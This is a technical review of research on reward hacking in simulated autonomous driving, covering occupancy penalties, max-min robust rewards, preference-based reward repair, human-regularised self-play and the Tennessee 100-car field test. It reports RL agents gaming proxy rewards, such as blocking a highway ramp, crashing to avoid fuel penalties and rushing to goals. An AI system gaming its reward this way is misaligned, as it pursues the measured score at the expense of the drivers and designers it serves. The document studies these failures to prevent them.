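Both possible rewards have a correlation of 0.94 with the proxy and an average of about 17. The max-min method scores each policy by the lower of its two returns. A policy that always blocks the ramp earns −30 under one reward and 76 under the other, so its score is −30. A policy that always keeps traffic flowing earns at least 19.8. The policy with the highest score keeps traffic flowing about 99.8% of the time and earns 19.9 under either reward.

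A real task has far more situations, so infinitely many rewards fit. Liu and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{R} \; J(\pi,R)$$

where $R$ ranges over the whole set. They solve the inner part with a formula, which saves them from training a second agent to search for the worst reward. With the mean set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, the policy maximises

$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

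Here $G$ is the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The worst reward agrees with the proxy only as much as the correlation requires, and otherwise gives low values to whatever the agent does more often than the reference policy.

Unlike ORPO's penalty, this one leaves out $G^2$, the part of the divergence that the proxy gain accounts for. The correlation already determines how that part affects the true reward, so only the rest can hide a fault.

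The max-min weight also has no upper limit, whereas ORPO's never exceeds one standard deviation of the proxy. At an assumed correlation of 0.1, the max-min weight reaches 9.9 standard deviations.

### When the designer knows the features

Few traffic engineers would value a blocked ramp at 76, and guarding against such rewards can make a policy needlessly cautious. Liu and colleagues offer a second version for designers who know which features the true reward measures but not how much each one counts. It considers only weighted sums of those features, with no negative weights:

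$$R = \theta_1 \times \text{speed} + \theta_2 \times \text{acceleration} + \theta_3 \times \text{headway}$$

The correlation, mean and standard deviation must still match. In each training round, the program calculates the worst weights for the current policy, and PPO then improves the policy against them.

The worst weights are also meant to show the designer on which features the policy is vulnerable. On the merge task, these weights differed between training and the finished policies. For the finished policies, headway had the largest or nearly the largest weight under every method, and acceleration had a small one. During training of the known-features policy, acceleration had the largest weight and headway fell to nearly zero, possibly because the program rescales and mixes the features during training. The two sets of weights may therefore not refer to the same quantities, and a designer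 could not safely use either set to decide which term to revise.

The features are a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues trained this version with the proxy's three features, which include speed but not commute time. The true reward was therefore outside the set of rewards they trained the policy to handle.

### Results on the merge task

The table shows the true reward and three worst-case returns, all calculated for a correlation of 0.3. The worst-case returns are in standard deviations above or below the reference policy, so the reference policy scores zero.

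| Policy | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, commute time in place of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −799 | −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Max-min with known features | −675 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

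(The same reference policy scored −2,280 in Laidlaw and colleagues' results, so the true rewards here are on a different scale.)

ORPO had the highest true reward. The max-min policy achieved about three quarters of ORPO's improvement over the reference policy, and the known-features version achieved nearly all of it. This column is somewhat biased toward ORPO because its recommended settings came from a search that used the true reward, while the max-min method's settings did not.

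The second column favours the max-min policy, which was trained on that quantity. Its worst case is about 70 times better than ORPO's but still far below zero, so a fleet that copied human drivers would beat all four trained policies on this measure. In theory, the max-min method should never finish below zero, because it can choose the reference policy. The score of −268 therefore means that training stopped far from the best solution, that the divergence estimate was poor, or both. The score is also useless as a safety guarantee for these cars, which actually improved on the reference policy by 12.7 standard deviations.

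The known-features policy has the only positive worst case in the table, 0.20, so it is guaranteed to bring at least a small improvement for any suitable weighting of speed, acceleration and headway. If commute time replaces speed, the worst case drops to −0.12 and improvement is no longer guaranteed.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the worst case. At each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features and calculated each policy's average return. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and the reference policy had the lowest average throughout. This test is better evidence for the method than the worst-case results, though it covers only rewards built from those three features.

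### ORPO's undertrained discriminator

The max-min method uses the same kind of discriminator as ORPO. Liu and colleagues' doubts about ORPO's original one come from its loss, which stayed at about 1.4 throughout training on the merge task. A discriminator that gives every moment even odds has a loss of

$$\ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 1.39$$

so this one appeared to have learned almost nothing. When Liu and colleagues let it make 200 passes through the data in each round of their own program, the loss fell below 0.2.

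A discriminator's loss can be flat even when the discriminator works. If the penalty is effective, the agent drives much like the reference policy, and even a perfect discriminator can barely distinguish the two. The original discriminator must also have learned something useful, because the weight on its penalty determined whether the cars blocked the ramp in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

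To isolate the effect of the longer schedule, Liu and colleagues retrained ORPO with no other changes. Its cars spent 0.018% of their time in situations unknown to the reference policy, down from 0.038%, and the worst case improved by about a third. But the true reward fell from −666 to −799, which erased about 40% of ORPO's gain over the reference policy. Training also took about ten hours instead of five.

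True reward may have fallen because of the penalty weight. A discriminator that detects more differences makes the penalty stronger, so a weight tuned for the weak discriminator was probably too high for the better one. Alternatively, the network may have memorised individual moments over the 200 passes, which would exaggerate the difference between the policies. Trying several weights with the longer schedule, and measuring the discriminator's loss on fresh drives, would help to show which explanation is right. For now, there is no evidence that a better discriminator would have improved the occupancy penalties' scores on the merge task.

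### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies for nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the policies for 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy on the true reward, scoring −750 and −733. The others scored between −1,034 and −1,428. ORPO, with the weights its formula gives for the same correlations, beat the reference policy at seven of the nine.

The worst-case rule selected 0.3, one of the two good settings, without access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues also varied the correlation used for evaluation. At 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the policy trained for 0.3 had a better worst case than those trained for 0.5 and 0.9.

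They attribute the poor results at low correlations to over-caution, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so a fleet that was too cautious to change anything would still score −1,004. The policies for correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 scored −1,428 and −1,313, so training made their driving worse. Errors in the discriminator's output are a more likely cause, since these policies have the heaviest penalties.

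The comparison with ORPO is also noisy. Its weights for correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 differ by only 4%, yet the first gave a true reward of −689 and the second −1,109. Such a small change should hardly affect the reward, so the results probably vary between training runs by much more than the one or two points that the published spreads suggest.

If a designer can find out the true reward for a sample of moments, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from that sample and planning for the lower end of its confidence interval. But the sample may miss the situation that matters. In the three-situation example, 100 random moments of human-like driving would have a 90% chance of containing no blocked ramp. The estimated correlation would then be 1, because the proxy and true rewards are identical everywhere else, and the penalty would vanish.

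### Correcting the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which they revised in November 2026, try to remove the fault itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's formula and adds a correction $g$:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

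A neural network calculates the correction from the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The correction starts at zero, so the first agent trains on the original proxy and learns to block the ramp.

The program then records drives by this agent and by the reference policy. An evaluator looks at pairs of drives, one from each policy, and says which is better. The program fits the correction to all the answers so far, trains a new agent on the repaired reward, and repeats the process. On the merge task, each round uses 19 drives from each policy and compares every possible pair, for 361 comparisons.

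The drives have to come from two different policies. An agent that always blocks the ramp produces drives that are all bad in the same way, so comparing them with one another reveals little about good driving. The reference policy provides the contrast, and it does not have to drive well. PBRR's results were largely unchanged when the reference policy was untrained and randomly initialised.

### The three parts of the loss

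The program fits the correction by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{+} + \lambda_2 L^{-}$$

The first part, $L_{\text{pref}}$, measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the evaluator's answers. It uses a standard formula for the probability that someone prefers drive 1 to drive 2:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total discounted rewards of the two drives. Suppose that the proxy gives 23 points to a drive with a blocked ramp and 17 to a human-like drive. According to the formula, an evaluator would prefer the human-like drive only 0.25% of the time. If the correction takes 9 points from the blocked drive, that probability rises to 95%.

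Adding 9 points to the human-like drive would fit the answer as well as lowering the blocked drive to 14. But human-like driving would then earn 26 points, more than the 20 for a smooth merge, and the next agent would copy the reference policy instead of looking for something better. Lowering the blocked drive keeps the smooth merge as the best option.

The third part of the loss, $L^-$, makes the program favour the second solution. It applies to pairs that the original proxy ranked wrongly, and penalises any correction to the drive that the evaluator preferred. The second part, $L^+$, applies to pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, and penalises corrections to either drive. Both rest on the assumption that faulty rewards usually score bad behaviour too high and seldom score good behaviour too low. In case this is wrong, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the number of correctly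 ranked pairs grows.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the evaluator answers without error, based on how far each drive falls short of the best possible one. In their experiments, the evaluator answers based on total reward and can make mistakes, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

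The method can also stop too early. Once the agent beats the reference policy and the repaired reward ranks the two correctly, further comparisons give no reason to change the reward, even if a much better way to merge exists.

### How repair did on the merge task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods. All of them use PPO, and those that use preferences get the same number of preferences per round.

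| Method | What it learns from preferences | Which drives it compares | Penalty for leaving the reference policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | A correction to the proxy | Agent against reference policy | No |
| Penalty only | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Learning from scratch | A whole new reward | Pairs it is least sure about, from both policies | No |
| Learning from scratch with a penalty | A whole new reward | Agent against reference policy | Yes |
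| Residual reward modelling | A correction, without the two extra loss terms | Pairs it is least sure about, from the agent | No |
| Residual reward modelling with a penalty | A correction, without the two extra loss terms | Agent against reference policy | Yes |

In the main experiment, which used three random seeds, PBRR ended up performing at least as well as every other method on the merge task. It had no early advantage over learning from scratch, which did equally well after the first two rounds. PBRR was more stable in later rounds, while other methods sometimes produced worse driving after receiving more preferences. A designer without access to the true reward would not notice such a drop and might stop when performance was low.

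PBRR also outperformed the penalty-only method, even though the researchers had tuned that method's penalty with the true reward. But PBRR received hundreds of judgements per round while the penalty-only method received none, so PBRR's advantage reflects extra information as well as a better algorithm. The penalty also relied on a weak reference policy.

To test for statistical significance, the researchers ran six more seeds of every method except penalty-only, which still had only three. The merge task was the only one of four environments in which PBRR did not significantly outperform every other method in the test. On that task, PBRR's central score was at least as high as the others' from the second round of comparisons onwards, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

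That score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the two best and two worst of the nine runs. It is a reasonable way to compare algorithms with erratic results, but it can mislead about safety because two of the nine fleets could block the ramp without affecting the score.

Further tests suggest that the loss matters more than the choice of drives on this task. When residual reward modelling used PBRR's loss, it learned about as efficiently as PBRR. Removing either $L^+$ or $L^-$ did no harm, but removing both made the driving worse and less stable.

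New policies trained on the repaired reward with different seeds also came close to the best achievable score, and longer training did not lead them back to blocking the ramp. To test a different fault, the researchers removed the main measure of traffic flow from the true reward. PBRR repaired the resulting reward after one round of comparisons.

### Simulated judges

A program, rather than a person, compared these drives. It calculated each drive's true reward and then sampled an answer from the preference formula. This is a common shortcut in such research, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting enough expert judgements would have been too expensive. But it means that every answer depended on the true reward, which PBRR is supposed to do without.

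The simulated judge was also probably far more reliable than a person. The formula makes mistakes only when two drives have similar totals, and a blocked ramp can lower the true reward by tens of thousands of points. The researchers tested noisier answers only on a small grid world. PBRR coped with slightly more noise there but did worse when they doubled the noise setting, which would reduce a 90% accurate judge to 75% accuracy.

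People would easily recognise a permanently blocked ramp, so they could probably supply the most important correction. Smaller differences would be harder to judge, since someone watching two recordings of busy traffic could hardly tell which had the shorter average commute, let alone weigh that against smoother acceleration. Judging all 361 pairs in a single round would take six hours at one minute each, though ranking the 38 drives instead could save time.

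PBRR also has people judge whole drives, so their answers don't reveal which moment was at fault. Judging short clips would help, but PBRR doesn't use them because a clip's total reward predicts human judgements poorly.

### What each method needs

All of these methods start from a proxy reward and a reference policy. They differ in what else the designer has to supply.

| Method | Correlation estimate | List of features | Reference policy | Human judgements |
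|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Needed to set the penalty weight by theory | No | Must drive acceptably | None |
| Max-min | Needed, or chosen by worst-case return | No | Must drive acceptably | None |
| Max-min with known features | Needed, or chosen by worst-case return | Yes | Must drive acceptably | None |
| PBRR | No | No | Can drive badly if it provides a contrast | Hundreds per round |

For the merge task, the list of features is the hardest of these inputs to supply, because a designer who thought to include commute time would already have found most of the fault. A correlation estimate requires less insight, but it describes ordinary driving and may miss a rare disaster. A reference policy takes the least effort to supply, because recordings of ordinary drivers are relatively easy to obtain.

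Of the inputs in the table, only human judgements can reveal a fault nobody had thought of, and only if the fault appears in the recordings. Once an agent has learned to block the ramp, the blocked ramp appears in almost every drive. But a fault that affects one drive in a hundred would have only a 17% chance of appearing among the agent's 19 drives in a round.

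## Does a penalty for departing from human driving make self-play agents safer?

Self-play agents cause fewer collisions with recorded human traffic if their training includes a penalty for departing from human driving. In a 2026 study, half an hour of recorded driving was enough to cut these collisions by two thirds. But the agents also left the road more often, and their advantage was smaller when the surrounding cars could react to them. Other developers have trained very safe agents without human data, though they had to write much longer reward functions.

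### Driving that works only among copies

A simple self-play reward gives a car 1 point for reaching its destination and takes away 1 point for hitting something or leaving the road. It has no term for which side of the road to drive on, the distance to other cars or the right of way. Two cars that meet on a narrow street can avoid a crash by both keeping left or both keeping right, and the reward is the same. Both cars run the same policy in self-play, so training can settle on either habit. A policy that settled on the left would fail among people who keep right.

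*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes a related problem. Agents that meet only copies of themselves may learn to drive much closer to other cars than human comfort and reaction times would allow.

Discounting also gives agents a reason to arrive sooner. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this reward with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Their drives lasted 38 steps of 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 64 steps for agents that were also penalized for departing from human driving. Arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points, and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. If a collision halfway through the trip subtracts 1 point and ends the trip, the faster trip earns more on average than a crash-free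 slower one as long as its crash risk is below about 10%.

### Human-regularised PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy, human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), starts with behavioural cloning. They took 200 traffic scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo recorded with sensors on its own cars. The cloned policy $\tau$ then serves as the reference policy while the agent's policy $\pi$ learns by self-play. Training minimises

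$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \text{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss and $\lambda$ is a small weight, such as 0.06. The penalty compares the two policies' actions in the situations that the agent reaches. It does not compare occupancy measures, so the guarantee behind ORPO does not cover it.

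The order of $\tau$ and $\pi$ matters. The formula weights each action by how often the human-like policy takes it, so the penalty is largest when the agent stops doing something that people do. If people brake 10% of the time in some situation and the agent brakes 0.1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.37. If those rates are swapped, it is about 0.10.

ORPO's KL version puts the two policies in the opposite order from HR-PPO's, so the penalty is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. In HR-PPO, an agent that takes such an action 20% of the time incurs a penalty of only 0.22. HR-PPO's order is therefore well suited to preserving habits such as braking for others, but does less to prevent new tricks such as parking on a ramp.

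Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the agents on 10,000 unseen scenes. In one test, the policy controlled every car. In the other, it controlled one car while the rest replayed their recorded movements.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions in replayed traffic | Off-road in replayed traffic | Goals reached in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a penalty | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
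| Self-play with a penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |
| Cloned policy alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |

Without the penalty, the agents collided three times as often in recorded traffic as among copies of themselves. The penalty nearly halved their collisions in recorded traffic but reduced them much less among copies, as expected if it mainly corrects conventions the agents share only with each other. Agents trained with the penalty avoided collisions in recorded traffic no better than the cloned policy, but they reached far more of their goals.

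### Half an hour of human driving

HR-PPO's collision rates were far too high for real use, and its simulator ran at only about 2,000 steps per second. The 2026 study repeats the idea in the much faster PufferDrive. In its method, "spiced self-play", the researchers again clone a reference policy from recordings of a human expert driving the Waymo car, freeze it, and train a new policy from scratch using PPO and the same KL penalty, weighted at 0.075. The new policy has about 650,000 parameters and trains for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

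The experiments varied the amount of human driving from 10 minutes to 30 hours and tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle is in front of the agent and the agent is moving towards it. The last column gives the share of drives that reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving in the penalty | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Clean, completed drives |
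|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, well outside the published error ranges. But the share of clean, completed drives hardly changed, because off-road events more than doubled. With 10 minutes of data, the smallest sample, the agents did worse on most of these measures than with no penalty at all. Fewer drives were clean, and total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

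The human recordings may explain some of the off-road events. When Cornelisse and colleagues converted the human drives into the simulator's fixed set of actions and replayed them, about 1.2% crossed a road edge. An agent that imitates those drives could learn the same small errors. This measure also counts clipping a kerb the same as driving into a ditch, so it is unclear how much the increase reduces safety.

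The severity of the collisions is better evidence that the penalty improves safety. The researchers estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the speed of the agent's vehicle, a common predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23.3% of these collisions without the penalty and 2.0% with it. That is roughly 40 to 50 severe collisions across the 10,000 scenes without the penalty and about one with it. The largest change in speed fell from about 33 to 17 mph (14.8 to 7.4 m/s). Cars trained with the penalty also kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions.

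Cornelisse and colleagues list only one random seed in their training settings, so the error ranges probably reflect variation between scenes, not between training runs. In the merge experiments, results varied greatly from one training run to another. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether 10 minutes of data is reliably harmful and whether the small differences between 30 minutes and 30 hours are due to chance.

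The agents also learned from more human data than the 30 minutes of driving. Self-play used up to 50,000 recorded scenes, each with a road map and the road users' starting and final positions. With only 10 scenes, agents with the 30-minute reference policy had an at-fault rate of 14%. Increasing the number of scenes reduced collisions twentyfold, whereas adding the penalty reduced them threefold. Maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than expert driving, but they still come from recordings of real traffic.

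The reference policy cloned from 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of its drives cleanly in replayed traffic, while the agent regularised towards it completed 97%. ORPO guarantees only that an agent will do no worse than its reference policy, which would be of little use with a reference this weak. Here the agent picks up habits, such as a typical speed, from the reference policy, but learns to drive well from the reward and billions of practice steps.

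Training by imitation alone gave worse results, even with far more data. A version of SMART, a model that predicts traffic movements, had an at-fault rate of 1.6% after training on all 52 days of driving in the dataset.

### Larger and more distant reference policies

A stronger reference policy might make the agents safer still. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a traffic model pretrained on about 500,000 scenes. The traffic model sees the whole scene, while each agent sees only what lies within 50 m. The agent's policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the traffic model.

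SPACeR adds the logarithm of the model's probability for each action to the agent's reward, so likelier actions receive more reward. It also penalises the KL divergence between the agent and the model. The KL term takes its arguments in the same order as ORPO's, so it mainly penalises actions that are improbable under the model.

The likelihood reward did little good by itself. An agent can earn it by always choosing the most common action, whereas real drivers vary. On a scale from 0 to 1 of how well simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, agents with the ordinary task reward scored 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, while adding the KL penalty gave 0.73. With the KL penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching a goal raised the score to 0.74. The reference policy already led the cars to make progress, and the goal reward had been making them rush.

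*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists the collision rates behind these realism scores. In this test, the policy controls all the vehicles, so the table shows how often agents collide when driving among copies of themselves.

| Method | Reference policy | Realism | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| HR-PPO | Cloned policy | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
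| SPACeR | Pretrained traffic model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 3.7% |

SPACeR's cars drove more like people than plain PPO's did, but they were hardly any safer. HR-PPO agents collided slightly more often than plain PPO agents. Chang and colleagues had to keep HR-PPO's penalty weight at 0.01 because larger values made training unstable, so this may not be a strong test of HR-PPO. They also trained for 1 billion steps, a twentieth of the training in spiced self-play.

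The quality of the traffic model mattered little. A model with only 0.3 million parameters scored 0.64 for realism, yet agents regularised towards it reached 0.73. This agrees with the spiced self-play result that an agent can greatly outperform its reference policy.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a reference policy from another city. Their method, NOMAD, clones a policy from 3,200 scenes in Boston, about eight hours of driving, and adapts it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. It uses Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of driving there. The agent starts as a copy of the Boston policy and trains by self-play on generated traffic. The KL divergence penalty takes the agent's policy and the Boston policy in the same order as in HR-PPO. Wang and colleagues chose this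 order so that the agent would keep likely human actions but could still add new ones where the map required them.

The unadapted Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of Singapore drives. After adaptation, success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when the researchers stopped training, and realism rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. Failures after leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of drives, and failures after a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

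These gains come from self-play on the local map as well as from the penalty. To separate the two, the researchers trained agents in Singapore with neither a cloned starting point nor a penalty. Those agents reached their goals about 99% of the time, more often than NOMAD's, but their realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70. Heavier penalties made the driving more realistic but reduced the number of completed trips. So in this comparison, human data made the driving more natural, but the agents completed somewhat fewer trips.

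### What an action penalty can miss

All four penalties, including those in the two largest studies here (spiced self-play and SPACeR), compare actions. The results above therefore don't show whether an occupancy penalty, which did slightly better on the merge task, would also do better in city traffic.

The penalty may help by slowing the cars down. In spiced self-play, regularised agents drove much more slowly than agents without the penalty, and their average distance ahead of or behind the human driver was 5.6 m, compared with 13.3 m without it. They still tended to reach their goals before the human did. Each goal is the place where the human driver was at the end of a recording of about 90 steps, and the regularised agents finished after 64 steps on average. A car that is slightly too fast incurs only a small action penalty at each step, but it ends up many metres ahead.

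An occupancy penalty could detect this drift, but it would need recordings of a reference policy that drives acceptably from start to finish. A policy that completes 37% of its drives would spend much of its time off the road or in collisions, and an occupancy penalty would encourage the agent to do the same. Action penalties can work with such a weak reference because they depend only on what the reference policy would do next in the agent's current situation. Researchers could avoid the problem by using the recorded human drives as the reference.

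### Safe driving without human data

Gigaflow, the 2025 self-play system that the Tartu researchers tried to follow, shows that human recordings are not essential. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, its developers instead used nine individually tuned reward terms and varied the training conditions. Wu and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan's standard test with surrounding cars that react. CaRL, which also uses no human demonstrations, scored 90.6, and the best purely imitative planner in the comparison scored 85.4.

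TerraZero, from the company Applied Intuition, takes this approach further and scored 94.2. Wu and colleagues argue that penalties like HR-PPO's keep an agent close to recorded behaviour and stop self-play from exploring freely. Recordings are mostly of routine driving, so they contain few crashes, roadworks or people running into the road. TerraZero takes only the road maps from recorded data and fills them with generated hazards, including jaywalkers, crashed cars and construction zones. It also varies the cars' size, handling and reward weights.

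This training seems to help with unusual situations. On InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes with hazards of this kind, the same TerraZero policy scored 70.9, while the best earlier rule-based planner scored 63.7. However, the comparison includes none of the four human-regularised methods, and TerraZero had practised on very similar hazards.

The results in the realism table challenge regularisation more directly. TerraZero matched SPACeR's realism for vehicles with a sixth of its collisions and no reference policy, though SPACeR was clearly more realistic for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.73 against 0.69. But the two systems also differ in their rewards, simulators, training traffic and size. TerraZero's policy for this test has about 6.7 million parameters and trained on 32 data-centre graphics processors, while SPACeR's has about 65,000 and trained on one. Several people worked on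 both systems and could run the missing comparison, training TerraZero with and without a penalty and changing nothing else.

TerraZero has to specify in its reward much of what a reference policy would otherwise provide. The reward for vehicles has 12 terms, including penalties for red lights, stop signs, poor lane position, harsh braking and reversing. Some terms have conditions that close loopholes. For example, a car earns the goal reward only if it arrives at less than 3 m/s, so it cannot earn it by speeding through the goal.

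A reward with more terms can also settle conventions that a simple one leaves open. TerraZero penalizes agents for facing the wrong way in a lane. One policy trained only on American maps drove on the left in Singapore and scored 0.747 for realism there, almost the same as a policy whose training had included Singapore. The map included the direction of each lane, so the agents didn't need recordings to learn which side to use. A map contains much less information about how long to wait for a hesitant driver or how large a gap feels safe.

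Spiced self-play needs only three reward terms, but researchers have tested it on a narrower task. Its agents receive no information about traffic lights, and its safety measures cover only collisions and leaving the road. The results therefore don't show whether human data would stop a car from driving around a red light's stop line, as one of the Tartu models did. Human data should help in principle, since human drivers rarely do this, but the reference policy would need traffic-light data as input to learn how people respond to the lights.

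### Is replayed traffic a fair test?

The main evidence for the penalty comes from tests in replayed traffic, where the other cars follow recorded paths and do not react to the agent. These tests are a useful check on self-play because an agent that relies on others to brake will crash. But they also produce collisions that real drivers would avoid, such as when a replayed car hits the back of an agent that drives more slowly than the human it replaced.

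The collisions that did not count as the agent's fault show this problem. Their rate, total collisions minus at-fault ones, was 0.6% of drives without a penalty, 1.3% with 30 minutes of human data and 2.5% with 10 minutes. Real drivers would have prevented many of these collisions by braking, so leaving them out of the main result is reasonable. But the rule for assigning fault is crude. An agent that pulls out of a side road and is struck from the side is not at fault under this rule, even if it should have given way.

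Replay also favours agents that drive like the recorded human. The surrounding drivers left room for that person's car, so an agent that stays near the same path at the same speed will still have room, while one that drives safely but differently may find another car in its way. The penalty therefore improves the score partly by keeping the agent in the space those drivers left.

Agents can also become good at the replay test without becoming better drivers in general. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents against replayed traffic, the agents' at-fault rate on the test fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than with any of the human-regularised policies. But these agents collided in 0.8–1.2% of drives among copies of themselves.

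The penalty looks less favourable when tested with cars that react. The researchers selected the 200 scenes in which the agent's path crossed the most other paths and ran each ten times, with either replayed traffic or cars that follow the IDM.

| Human driving in the penalty | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
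| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty lowered the at-fault rate by 2.3 percentage points in replayed traffic and 1.0 point in IDM traffic. With 3 hours, it lowered the IDM rate by 0.2 points. For agents trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the penalty with 30 minutes of data slightly raised the IDM rate, from 3.2% to 3.5%. The published errors are about 0.3 to 0.5 points, and repeating the same 200 scenes makes the results look more precise than they are. Only the policy with 30 hours of data has a fairly clear advantage in both kinds of traffic.

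IDM cars are not a fair substitute for people either, because they don't swerve or misjudge gaps. In nuPlan's test, the recorded human drive scores only 82 out of 100 when replayed among IDM cars, lower than many automated planners. This is because the human driver was reacting to the original traffic, and the IDM cars move differently.

Wang and colleagues tested for private conventions more directly by pairing policies from five separate training runs. NOMAD's agents reached their goals as often with partners from another run as with their own copies. All five policies had started from the same Boston policy and were penalized for departing from it, which may be why their habits were compatible. The same test on agents trained without a penalty would show whether human data made the difference.

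Learned drivers that behave like people and also react would make a better test than either recordings or the IDM. Chang and colleagues used SPACeR's agents this way to evaluate 38 driving programs. Scores from SPACeR agreed less with scores from replayed traffic than those from an imitation-based simulator did, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's agents react more realistically. But unrealistic reactions could also reduce the agreement. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how the same programs perform among real people.

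## Do the findings hold outside the simulator?

Little of the evidence on reward hacking in driving comes from real roads. The main road test took place in Tennessee in 2022, when about 100 cars with a learned speed controller joined rush-hour traffic. Before the test, the developers had to close several loopholes in simulation. Nobody appears to have tried to reproduce the blocked ramp on a real highway. The studies of occupancy penalties, reward repair and human-regularised self-play all ran in simulation. For cars that plan from camera images, much of the evidence is a benchmark score computed on recorded scenes, and many developers now train on that score.

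### One hundred cars in Tennessee

*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes a trial on Interstate 24 near Nashville as the largest mobile traffic control experiment to date. The trial aimed to smooth stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows and speeds up again for no visible reason, wasting fuel. A car can damp a wave by leaving a larger gap in front and easing off as the gap shrinks, so that the drivers behind brake less. People steered the test cars, and the policy controlled only the cars' speed.

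*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) reports that the learned policy ran on 97 of 100 cars in a mixed fleet of Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) mentions 100 Nissans instead.

The developers trained the policy with PPO in a single-lane simulator. The first car replays a speed recording from the same highway, the trained car follows it, and 24 IDM cars follow the trained car. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe a related policy that sets the car's acceleration directly. They chose IDM settings that make small disturbances grow into waves at speeds below 18 m/s. They trained the policy on 50-second pieces of only four recorded drives. Its network had four layers of 64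 units, compared with four layers of 512 in the merge task.

### Five versions of the reward

Jang and colleagues list five versions of the reward and what the simulated cars did under each.

| Version | Main change to the reward | Behaviour in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid penalties and left very large gaps |
| 2 | A constant bonus per step, and a penalty for gaps outside a set range | Cars still crashed and left large gaps, and most policies worsened fuel economy |
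| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 cars behind also counts | No more crashing or stopping, but cars kept the largest gap allowed |
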